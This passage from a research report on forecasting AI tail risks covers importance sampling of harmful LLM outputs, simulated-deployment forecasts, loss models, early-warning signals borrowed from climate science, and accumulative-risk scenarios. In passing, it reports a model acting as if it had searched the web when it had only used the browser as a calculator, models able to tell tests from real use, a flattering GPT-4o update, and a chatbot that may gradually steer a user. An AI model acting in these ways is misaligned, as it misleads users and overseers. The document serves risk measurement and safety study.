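Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence because sampling enough responses to find rare harmful ones takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation needed. They first showed that checking a single response to each request can miss much of the risk. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. When each model gave only its most likely response, between 0.3% and 16.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer, depending on the model.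 After 10,000 responses to each request, between 17.9% and 99.5% had produced at least one.

Their method is importance sampling. The researchers make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the difference. With k responses x₁ to x_k, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

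where h is 1 if an automated judge rates the response harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose half of 500 responses from the copy are harmful, and each of these is 5,000 times likelier under the copy than under the original. Each then counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, and the estimate is 1 in 10,000. Had the researchers taken 500 responses from the original model instead, they would have had only a 5% chance of seeing any failure.

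The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. Estimating probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 took about 500 responses. The comparison is weak for lower probabilities, because the benchmark of 10,000 plain samples would contain one harmful response or none.

Rewording a request without trying to trick the model often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the probability rose from about 1 in 200 billion to 1 in 700. A developer who tests only one wording of each request could therefore miss most of the risk.

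Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the riskiest unseen query. They made 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, then used a random 30% of the rewordings to forecast the riskiest of the other 70%. The forecasts were close, but the test was easy because nearly every request had rewordings in both sets and the second set was only 2.3 times larger than the first. The result is stronger evidence for the measurements than for long-range extrapolation.

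The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside researchers can't use it on most commercial models. It also depends on a fallible judge, and the experiments covered only single replies by models that don't reason step by step before answering. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that methods of this kind may themselves be dangerous because they deliberately produce many severe failures. This danger is small for rude or dishonest text but greater for an agent with access to real systems.

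### When deployment differs from the test

All these forecasts assume that people will use the model much as the testers did. Schwarzer and Niekum broke this assumption in the password game by using the mildest kind of attack in testing and the other kinds in deployment. The typical error of the untrained model's forecast grew from a factor of about 57 to about 5,000. They also prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their riskiest members.

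In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply in recent ChatGPT conversations. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies to forecast how often each would occur after release, then compared the forecasts with real use. For three releases in the GPT-5 series, most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

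The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers can fix, rather than from changes in what users asked. However, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was more useful for behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, and it usually predicted the direction of those changes correctly.

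Real conversations also reduce the risk that a model behaves better because it can tell it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests, but only about 5% of those from real use.

This approach counts failures directly, so it can't measure the rarest ones. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%). They also warn that old conversations may not reveal what happens when a new model can do new things.

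Attackers create another difference, because they repeat whatever works. In the earlier example, the riskiest of a million queries makes the model fail once in 340 attempts, which hardly matters if one person sends it once. If that person posts it online and 100,000 others try it, the model fails about 290 times within days. These failures arrive in a cluster even though the model and its elicitation probabilities haven't changed.

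Jones and colleagues suggest calculating elicitation probabilities on live traffic, so that a developer could see the highest value rising before any failure occurs. This would be one of the few warnings that don't depend on earlier losses. They have not tested this approach in a real deployment.

### From failures to losses

To forecast cumulative harm, an analyst has to connect the chance of a failure to the size of the loss. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss from one decision as

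$$E[\text{loss}] = P(F) \times P(H \mid F, A) \times E[S \mid H]$$

F is a failure, H is harm, A is the degree of automation and S is the severity of the harm. The experiments above estimate only P(F). The second factor depends on whether anything stops a failure before it does damage, and the third on what is at stake.

To calculate the crossing hazard, the analyst needs the whole distribution of loss sizes instead of an average severity:

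$$h(t) = \nu \, \bar p \, c \; P(Z > L - X(t))$$

Here ν is the number of queries per year, p̄ is the average chance that a query produces a failure, and c is the chance that a failure causes a loss. Their product is λ.

In the example, a billion queries a year produce about 30 failures. Suppose the remaining gap to the threshold is $1 billion and one in ten failures causes a loss of at least $1 million, so λ is 3 a year. If the losses follow a Pareto distribution, the hazard is about 0.01% a year when α is 1.5 and 2.4% a year when α is 0.7. A tenfold error in the failure forecast would change the hazard tenfold, while moving α between these two values changes it about 250-fold, so most of the uncertainty would remain even if the failure rate were known exactly.

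Srivastava and Sah's main example shows how hard it is to estimate the formula's inputs from past losses. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah assume a 90% chance that a failure would cause harm and a maximum loss of $500 million, and conclude that the chance of failure was 98%. This treats the actual loss as if it were the expected loss, but a single disaster is compatible with a 98% chance of failure or a one-in-a-thousand chance.

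The factors also depend on one another. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a capable attacker hides the evidence and races to prevent repairs, so damage is hardest to undo when it is largest. Suppose half of all failures put $1,000 at risk and do harm 10% of the time, while the other half put $1 million at risk and do harm 90% of the time. Multiplying the average chance of harm by the average amount at risk gives about $250,000 per failure, but the correct average is about $450,000.

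*R-BED* avoids this error by measuring severity only among failures that led to harm, and it lists the evidence each factor requires. Ordinary tests can provide the failure rate. For the second factor, testers would have to cause failures on purpose and record how often the safeguards stop them. For the third, they would need records of real consequences. *R-BED* also warns that a forecast based only on failures leaves out harm that occurs without any failure, for instance when someone misuses a system that works as intended.

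For a few behaviours, the measure of failure is almost a measure of loss. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model produces extremely long replies, which waste computing power roughly in proportion to their length. In each round, the method keeps the prompts with the longest replies and searches near them for prompts with even longer ones. It then estimates the probability by multiplying the shares of prompts kept in each round. Three rounds that each keep a tenth of the prompts reach events that have a 1 in 1,000 chance. The method worked with as few as 200 queries and needed no access to the model's internals. However, the prompts are artificial strings of words, so the probabilities are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how often such replies occur in real use.

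Limits on what a system can do offer a more general link between the failure rate and the total loss, because a developer can check them before release. If separate software rejects every refund above $500, whatever the model writes, then 30 mistaken refunds cost at most $15,000. The losses are no longer heavy-tailed, so the developer can use a forecast of the failure rate to forecast the total. An agent that can delete a production database has no such limit. Testing might show that it will do so about once a year, but the loss would depend on whose database it was and whether it was backed up.

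## Warning signs before abrupt change: tests in climate, ecology and finance

Lakes, ocean currents and animal populations sometimes change abruptly after long periods of apparent stability. Theory predicts that before one kind of abrupt change, a system loses stability, so it recovers more slowly from small disturbances and its fluctuations become larger and last longer. If AI incidents behaved like this, an analyst could detect an approaching change before losses rose. But these signs don't appear when a single large shock causes the change, and scientists disagree about what they mean even for systems with long records.

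### Critical slowing down

Let x be the difference between a fish population and its normal level. Storms and disease keep disturbing the population, and it drifts back at a recovery rate κ:

$$dx = -\kappa x\,dt + \sigma\,dB$$

Here dB stands for small, normally distributed shocks, and σ is their strength. If nothing else happens, a disturbance shrinks by a factor of e^(−κ) in one unit of time. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, use this model to derive two quantities that an analyst can measure without knowing κ:

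$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\kappa}, \qquad \text{autocorrelation} = e^{-\kappa \Delta t}$$

The autocorrelation is the correlation between measurements taken Δt apart. With σ = Δt = 1, the model gives these values.

| Recovery rate κ | Time for half of a disturbance to fade | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 5 | 0.90 |

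When κ falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance rises tenfold because old disturbances haven't faded by the time new ones arrive. The autocorrelation also rises because each measurement largely reflects the one before. Scientists call this slower fading critical slowing down.

A system slows down in this way as it approaches a fold, the point where a stable state disappears, as in Pinter's model of AI agents. The system is like a ball in a valley that gradually flattens. The ball rolls back to the bottom more and more slowly, and κ reaches zero when the valley vanishes.

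In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues argued that very different systems show these symptoms, so an analyst might detect an approaching fold without understanding the system in detail. In their simulated fish population, heavier harvesting raised the standard deviation of fluctuations more than fivefold and the autocorrelation from 0.76 to 0.90. They also cited laboratory experiments in which lasers and neurons slowed down near critical points.

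Ditlevsen and Johnsen insist that variance and autocorrelation both have to rise. Doubling the strength of the shocks quadruples the variance without changing the system's stability or the autocorrelation. If only the autocorrelation rises, κ could have fallen only if the shocks also weakened by exactly enough to keep the variance from rising. Scheffer and colleagues cite a study that found rising autocorrelation before eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past, but Ditlevsen and Johnsen object that the variance did not rise in some of these cases.

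### Three kinds of abrupt change

Loss of stability is only one way for a system to change abruptly. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) distinguishes it from a random shock that pushes a stable system out of its normal state, and from outside conditions that change too fast for the system to follow. (The technical names are bifurcation-induced, noise-induced and rate-induced tipping.)

A random shock knocks the ball over the ridge while the valley keeps its shape. A fast change in conditions moves the valley sideways faster than the ball can roll back. In both cases κ can stay constant until the ball crosses the ridge, so neither the variance nor the autocorrelation has to rise.

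AI could produce all three. Agents might lose stability as they gradually share more tools, a faulty update could be the shock, and a new model could give attackers abilities faster than defenders can adapt.

Ditlevsen and Johnsen found no significant rise in variance or autocorrelation before any of the Dansgaard–Oeschger events, abrupt warmings during the last ice age that are recorded in Greenland's ice. The times between warmings also fit an exponential distribution, as they would if the warmings occurred at random at a constant rate. Ditlevsen and Johnsen concluded that random fluctuations had caused the warmings and that nobody could have predicted them much in advance.

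### What heavy-tailed shocks change

The equation above assumes normally distributed shocks. Under such shocks, a system needs a long run of pushes in the same direction to cross a distant boundary, and the average wait grows exponentially with the square of the distance. With heavy-tailed shocks, the average wait grows only as a power of the distance because a single big jump is enough, as Wang and Rhee note, and such a jump comes without any warning signal.

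Heavy tails also affect when a crossing is likely. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) uses a standard model of a fold in which halving κ also halves the distance to the boundary. If shocks are normally distributed, the average wait for a random crossing depends mainly on a factor e^E, and halving the distance cuts E to an eighth. If E starts at 24, it drops to 3, and crossings become several hundred million times as frequent. With such shocks, nearly all crossings therefore happen close to the fold, after the signals have had time to appear.

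If the shocks instead follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, halving the distance makes crossings only 2.8 times as frequent. The system may well cross while it is still far from the fold and every indicator looks normal.

When α is below 2, the variance also stops working as an indicator. The true variance of x is infinite whatever κ is, and the variance measured in any real record depends mostly on the largest shock. At α = 1.5, there is about a 6% chance that a long stretch of data has at least ten times the variance of the stretch before it, even though nothing has changed. When shocks are normal, a fall in κ from 1 to 0.1 produces the same tenfold increase.

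Autocorrelation is more reliable after an enormous shock, because the record then mostly shows the system returning to normal. If the shock pushes x to 1,000, x falls to about 370 after one unit of time when the recovery rate κ is 1, but only to about 900 when κ is 0.1. An analyst can therefore learn a lot about stability from a large shock that the system survives. But a big enough shock can carry even a system that recovers quickly over the boundary at once.

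### False alarms in records of past collapses

Researchers often test warning signals on systems that have already collapsed, which makes the signals look better than they are. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) compare this mistake to a California trial in which a mathematics instructor testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The lower courts convicted a man who matched, but in a population of millions, several innocent people might match too. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968.

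Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They kept all conditions constant, so the population never lost stability and there should have been no warning signs. It collapsed by chance in 266 simulations. Before these collapses, variance and autocorrelation had often risen much more strongly than in the simulations as a whole.

The collapse itself raised both indicators. A stable population keeps returning to its normal size, so it can reach the threshold only through a rapid run of bad luck, during which each measurement is close to the last and far from the average. Boettiger and Hastings got no false alarms when they fitted a model of an approaching fold to the same 266 records, but they warn that such models can have the same problem.

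The ecologist John Drake suggested that the pattern might still be useful for forecasting chance collapses. Boettiger and Hastings (2013) replied in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* with simulations of a system that has only one stable state and so can't collapse. They selected the runs in which it strayed at least 3.6 standard deviations from normal, and found the same rising indicators. The pattern accompanies any large fluctuation, including those that end harmlessly. It also gives little time to act, because these excursions, though rare, are fast.

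Even if a signal is real, a high success rate on past collapses is a poor guide to how often its alarms are correct. Suppose 1% of monitored systems collapse in a decade, and the indicators rise before 80% of collapses but also in 10% of the systems that stay stable. A study of past collapses would find an 80% success rate, but only about 7% of systems with rising indicators would collapse.

*Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* examined two transitions from a wet to a dry climate in Africa, about 6,000 and 379,000 years ago. In both, the climate began to flicker, or jump back and forth between two states, more than a thousand years beforehand, with extreme events that lasted 20 to 80 years and recurred regularly. Whether flickering is a useful warning depends on how often a climate flickers without changing permanently, which can't be estimated from two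 cases in which it did change.

Boettiger and Hastings recommend experiments with many copies of the same system, because researchers can then count the copies that don't collapse as well as those that do. Ecologists have run such experiments with laboratory populations, and have also manipulated whole lakes. An AI company could run similar experiments with simulated networks of agents.

### When will the Atlantic circulation collapse?

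The most ambitious use of these signals is a forecast for the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen predicted that it would collapse around the middle of this century. (Peter Ditlevsen had also co-written the 2010 paper that called early warning of future climate jumps possible "wishful thinking".)

Continuous measurements of the circulation began only in 2004, so the forecast relies on sea surface temperatures in part of the North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen subtracted double the global average to remove the effect of global warming, then calculated the variance and autocorrelation over a moving 50-year window. Both rose above their earlier range in the window centered around 1970. That window ends around 1995, so an observer could not have seen the change until then.

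They assumed that the circulation was approaching a fold at a constant speed from 1924 on, and extrapolated to the date when κ reaches zero. That date depends on how much global warming they subtract.

| Multiple of the global average subtracted | Estimated year of collapse | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| 2 | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| 3 | 2068 | 2037–2101 |

They prefer a multiple of 2 because it best matches more direct estimates of the circulation. An earlier version of Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's paper put the collapse in 2057, with an interval from 2034 to 2128.

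Even if the model is right, the signals are useful for only a limited time. With the estimated parameters, a 50-year window of data is enough to detect the rise in variance reliably only from about 60 years before the critical point. In the last 20 years or so, a random jump is likely to happen before the critical point is reached.

In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (2024), Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues tested the forecasting method on 10,000 simulated records from a system that can't tip. The records had a downward trend, and successive shocks became more strongly correlated over time, as can happen in real climate data. The method predicted a date of collapse for every record. Extrapolating the autocorrelation gave a date for about three-quarters of them. A third technique, which corrects for changes in the shocks, still gave a date for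 about half, because its estimate of κ drifted up or down at random.

In simulations of a real fold, the Ditlevsens' method worked well when all its assumptions held. It predicted collapse too early when the shocks became more correlated, and too late when the measurements became more accurate over time. The method's assumption of constant speed is also doubtful for the future. According to Ben-Yami and colleagues, the warming effect of carbon dioxide would keep rising at its past pace only in a scenario with no climate policy and a rapidly growing fossil-fuel economy.

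Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen checked that the rise in both indicators was statistically significant before estimating a date. The rise is evidence that something changed, although a change in the shocks to the circulation could also explain it. The date has much less support, because the method produces one whether or not a collapse is coming. Ben-Yami and colleagues don't rule out a collapse, but they conclude that the historical data can't be used to predict when the circulation will reach a critical point, even if it is approaching one.

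Scientists still disagree about whether the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) is losing stability. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) supports the warning that it is, while *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) disputes that the currents have weakened so far. According to *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, none of the latest-generation climate models shows an abrupt collapse this century, although the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has less confidence in that result than it used to.

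### Better signals

Climate models suggest that the general signals may need centuries of data. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, simulated a collapse and got up to 250 years of warning, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. Research cited in *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic* found that direct measurements would have to continue for 29 to 67 years just to detect a decline in the circulation.

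A signal based on the mechanism of collapse may need less data. In another simulated collapse, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, found that the usual statistical signals depended on which years they analysed. They proposed monitoring how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. This transport reached a minimum before the collapse. Van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, found a more visible sign in their simulation, where the Gulf Stream moved 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Both signals come from simulations, so their false-alarm rate in the real ocean is unknown.

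Knowing the mechanism also helps an analyst choose what to measure. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with several interacting variables, the usual indicators may rise only very close to the critical point. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) adds that a measurement gives warning only if it strongly reflects the part of the system that is losing stability. For example, if that part contributes 1% of the variance of a measured series and its variance rises tenfold, the variance of the whole series rises by only 9%.

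Machine learning models can also be trained to recognise the data that precede a collapse. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) reports that such detectors succeed on artificial data, but that researchers have rarely tested them on real data. Few real collapses are available to learn from, and a detector trained on simulations may fail on a system that works differently. Hand-made indicators can have a similar weakness. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) warns that researchers can choose variables, filters and alarm levels that detect past tipping points accurately but give false alarms, or no alarm at all, in future cases.

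### Markets and dragon kings

Financial markets have far more data than the climate, but their warning signs are inconsistent. Scheffer and colleagues note that volatility rises before some major market events, while others follow a calm period. Stocks also tend to move together more when the market falls. If a pattern predicts prices, traders exploit it until it disappears. Attackers could undermine an indicator of AI risk in a similar way if they learned what it measured.

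The physicist Didier Sornette argues that some extreme events, which he calls dragon kings, are more predictable than ordinary large ones. He believes that a special mechanism produces them and that they don't belong to the same distribution as other events. For example, investors may copy one another and push prices up faster and faster until the bubble bursts. If the mechanism leaves traces in the data, an analyst could predict the crash, even though crashes with ordinary causes remain unpredictable.

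An event's size alone can't show that it is a dragon king because, as with the Binance theft, an ordinary Pareto distribution can produce a loss several times larger than any before it. An analyst also needs evidence of the mechanism from before the event. Forecasts of when a bubble will burst need the same tests that Ben-Yami and colleagues applied to the Atlantic, since a method that finds an end date in every rising price has no predictive value. A fair record would include every bubble forecast, not only those that preceded a crash.

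### What AI data would need

An early-warning test for AI needs frequent measurements of one quantity over a long period, while the system slowly approaches a threshold. Such records are scarce even in climate science. *Tipping points and cascading transitions* identifies the need for long, continuous and detailed data as a major obstacle.

An analyst needs to track a quantity that returns to normal after a disturbance, such as the number of unresolved faults or the rate of new incidents. Cumulative loss, X(t), is unsuitable because it never falls. Its κ is therefore always zero, and its autocorrelation is close to 1 in both safe and dangerous periods.

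The more slowly a system recovers, the longer the record must be. By Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's formula, using the variance to detect a halving of the recovery rate, κ, requires a record roughly 100 times as long as the normal recovery time, 1/κ. This is a little over three months if the system normally recovers in a day, and about eight years if it takes a month.

AI may change too much while an analyst collects enough data to detect a warning sign. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024, or about 50% every 100 days. If a system takes a month to recover from a disturbance, its models and users will probably have changed several times before the analyst has enough data.

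Kolt and colleagues suggest paying attention to how closely AI systems are connected to one another and to infrastructure. They also point to feedback loops, such as models learning from text that other models wrote. These could make a system less stable, but they don't define an indicator for connectedness or feedback loops, or test one on data. Perrier's tipping model doesn't provide an indicator either.

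When one system drives another, the driving system may be the best place to look for warning signs. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* examines such systems and shows that in some cases only the driving system gives a usable warning. A model provider that tracks its own faults every minute might therefore see signs of instability that never appear in its customers' loss records.

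Chains of incidents, as described by the Hawkes process, offer a more specific candidate. If an incident's triggering effect fades exponentially at a rate β, and the branching ratio is n, a burst of incidents dies away at the rate

$$\kappa = \beta(1-n)$$

The recovery rate is therefore β/2 when n is 0.5, β/10 when n is 0.9, and zero when n reaches 1, where a chain can sustain itself. This decline in the recovery rate is critical slowing down. The variance of the number of incidents also rises with n. Over long periods it is 1/(1 − n)² times the mean, which is 4 times the mean when n is 0.5 and 100 times when n is 0.9.

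Public incident counts are poorly suited to this test. If triggering caused all of the high variance in Abraham and colleagues' deepfake data, n would be about 0.7, but some of that variance came from changes in the underlying rate.

A company that runs a network of agents could measure recovery directly. Scheffer and colleagues suggest disturbing an ecosystem and timing its return to normal. The disturbance can be very small, so the test carries little risk. An engineer could likewise introduce a harmless fault into a test network and record how long the resulting errors last.

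If the effect of an error fades in about a minute and n is 0.5, the network recovers in about two minutes, so 100 recovery times take a little over three hours. The company could then notice n rising over several weeks as it connected more agents. If a software update raised n from 0.5 to 1.2 overnight, the network would become unstable before anyone could measure the slowdown.

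## Scenarios and expert judgement where no losses have been recorded

The methods in the previous sections all use data, whether losses, failed tests or measurements of a system as it recovers. No such data exist for the outcomes that people fear most from AI, such as the collapse of a society or a pandemic started with an AI-designed pathogen. Researchers have instead written scenarios of how these outcomes could happen and asked experts how likely the outcomes are. Researchers can use the scenarios to decide what to measure, but there is little evidence that experts can estimate such probabilities even to within a factor of ten.

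### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh compares two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. The decisive hypothesis is that a single abrupt event causes the catastrophe. The usual example is a superintelligent system that is told to make as many paperclips as possible, takes the resources people need and stops anyone from switching it off. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

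In the decisive case, a single system that can reach almost every part of the economy causes all the damage, and nothing slows it down. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each damage a few connected parts of society. Damage in one part worsens the damage in others, and society gradually loses its ability to correct itself.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a "perfect storm" scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Mass surveillance has spread from authoritarian states to democracies, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth.

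In one scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. People no longer trust official information, which makes it harder to restore order. Errors in AI systems spread to hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

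Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how likely any of this is. She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies and supply chains recovered.

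### A threshold that falls

So far, the threshold L has stayed fixed while cumulative loss, X(t), rises towards it. In the accumulative hypothesis, L also falls, because a weakened society can withstand less. Suppose each dollar of harm lowers the threshold by b dollars once the damage has been done:

$$L(t) = L_0 - b\,X(t)$$

The remaining gap is then L₀ − (1 + b)X(t). The earlier example had 100 Pareto losses a year with a minimum of $1 million, α = 1.5 and a threshold of $1 billion. After a typical first year, X(t) is $300 million.

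| Fall in L per dollar of harm | Remaining gap | Crossing hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $700 million | 0.54% |
| $1 | $400 million | 1.25% |
| $2 | $100 million | 10% |

If each dollar of harm lowers L by $2, the expected total meets the threshold after about 13 months instead of three years and four months. Shortly before that, when the gap is down to $10 million, an ordinary loss can trigger the collapse, because losses of at least $10 million occur about three times a year.

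An analyst who tracked only X(t) would see a total of $330 million and believe two-thirds of the original margin was left. The analyst would also have to measure L to foresee the crossing, and Kasirzadeh leaves open how to do that.

### Harm without incidents

Some gradual harms may never appear in X(t) because they can happen without an accident or a victim who files a claim. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence over their economies, cultures and governments as AI becomes better than human experts at running them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises this as a process in which workers lose their jobs and then their say in economic decisions, AI-generated material comes to dominate culture, and AI-run bureaucracies govern efficiently without democratic participation. Institutions slowly stop serving human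 interests, and the change is effectively irreversible.

As *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument, economies, states and cultures serve people today because they need human labour, thought and consent. People can therefore put pressure on them by striking, shopping elsewhere or voting. If AI replaces what people contribute, these forms of pressure may weaken.

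Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that safety assessments focus on vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents, and so underestimate harms that build up through repeated use. They call this "trajectory neglect". Their example is a chatbot user who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the chatbot may learn which explanations the user accepts and make alternatives harder for the user to consider.

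Incident databases miss harms such as a user of an AI assistant becoming more isolated, partly because there is no single event to report. The cause is also unclear, since the assistant may have made the user more isolated, or the user may have turned to it because they were already lonely. Measuring the harm requires deciding what counts as harm and over what period, and an average across all users can hide a group that is getting worse.

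Tiny effects could add up to a large total. If bad AI advice cost each of a billion users $1 a year, the harm would total $1 billion a year, but no database would have an entry for it. Once measured, such harm should be easy to forecast, because an average over a billion people hardly varies by chance. The main exception would be a change that affects many users at once, such as a change to the assistant.

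Li and colleagues support their argument with research on social media. In one study, people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage expressed more of it later. In another, the link between social media use and well-being was positive for some adolescents, negative for others and small or absent for the rest. They present these findings as a guide to what researchers should investigate and don't claim that chatbots have the same effects. They also mention studies in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness. A provider could learn more by switching off an assistant's memory for a random group of volunteers and comparing them with other volunteers over several months.

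### Resistance and repair

Jedlička argues that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes matters worse. In these scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often resisted, regulated or redirected new technologies. Drawing on the historian Alex Roland, Jedlička argues that technology creates options, but people decide whether to take them.

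This criticism applies better to Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario than to her general hypothesis. Her diagram of accumulating risk has a zigzag line for temporary recoveries, and she asks how to recognise when corrective feedback can no longer contain the damage. In her account, people's resistance makes things worse. When citizens oppose surveillance, for instance, governments respond by increasing it.

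A simple equation makes the disagreement more precise. Let D be the damage to society that nobody has yet repaired, m the new damage each year, g the rate at which existing damage causes more, and ρ the rate at which people repair it:

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = m + (g - \rho)D$$

If the repair rate ρ is larger than g, the damage levels off at m/(ρ − g). If g is larger, the damage grows faster and faster. Suppose m is $300 million and g is 0.5. Damage levels off at $600 million when ρ is 1 and at $3 billion when ρ is 0.6, but it grows without limit when ρ is 0.4. Jedlička is right that a scenario without repair proves little, since setting ρ to zero guarantees unlimited growth, but adding repair prevents that growth only if ρ is larger than g.

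Kulveit and colleagues argue that strikes and elections work only while companies and governments need workers and voters, which is a reason ρ might fall over time. Jedlička's opposition would therefore have to come early, before people lost that power.

Opposition can also increase harm. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an abrupt social change that people bring about because they expect very advanced AI, whether or not it arrives. The comparison is to a bank run, in which customers cause a sound bank to fail by withdrawing their money because they believe it will fail. A similar panic about AI could be a regime change with no warning in the record of AI losses. Jedlička's critique adds possible futures but gives no reason to expect less total harm.

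Researchers could test whether resilience is falling by measuring how quickly society recovers from shocks. In the equation, a small disturbance fades at the rate ρ − g, which plays the same role as the recovery rate κ in the previous section. For example, researchers could record how long utilities take to restore power after cyberattacks of similar size, or how long a false story keeps spreading after a correction. If recovery times lengthened as AI use grew, and most in the places that used AI most, that would support Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. Stable or shorter times would count against it.

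If recovery times typically vary by a factor of 2.7 in either direction, the test needs about 33 comparable shocks before the change and 33 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that they have doubled. Local power cuts and software outages are common enough for this, but continent-wide blackouts are too rare. A society that recovers well from small shocks might still fail under a large one.

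Evidence of correction should also include what happened after people objected. OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update is a clear example of correction because it removed the cause of the complaints. A protest that changes neither the product nor the law shows that people are unhappy, but not that society is repairing the damage.

### Pricing events that have never happened

Insurers already estimate losses from events that have never happened. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, American insurers must report what they would lose in hypothetical attacks described in detail. In one scenario, a car bomb explodes at a street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023 and spreads radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres downwind. Insurers estimate the resulting property damage, lost business and workers' medical costs.

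Carpenter and colleagues propose doing the same for AI. They divide possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those somebody has imagined but that haven't happened, and those that have happened. In each round of their process, an agency moves one event from the first group to the second by writing a detailed scenario, such as a terrorist using AI to design a nerve agent and releasing it on the New York subway. Underwriters, who price risks for insurers, then estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The agency adds their figures to its estimates from real losses and publishes the result.

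The people who write disaster scenarios should not be the underwriters who judge how likely they are. Someone who has worked out every step of a disaster may find it too plausible, while an independent underwriter can read the same scenario and give it a probability close to zero. Carpenter and colleagues see this separation as a safeguard against regulators banning a technology because of a frightening but very unlikely scenario. It works only if the underwriters are less alarmed by the scenarios than the writers are.

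In the terrorism exercise, insurers mainly estimate the size of the loss, so it is a precedent for only half of this proposal. The other half, estimating how often an event would happen, is much harder. Every added detail makes a scenario less likely. If a scenario has five steps and each has a 10% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole scenario has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Underwriters therefore have to estimate the rate of a whole class of similar attacks, and the classes must not overlap, or the total will count some attacks twice.

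Scenarios can help with early warning even if nobody trusts the probabilities assigned to them. In the subway example, the terrorist has to ask the AI for a suitable compound and get into a laboratory before anyone is hurt. Carpenter and colleagues suggest monitoring for such queries and checking laboratories when a query is detected. An AI company could watch for these steps before any loss has occurred.

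### What the comparison with past losses proves

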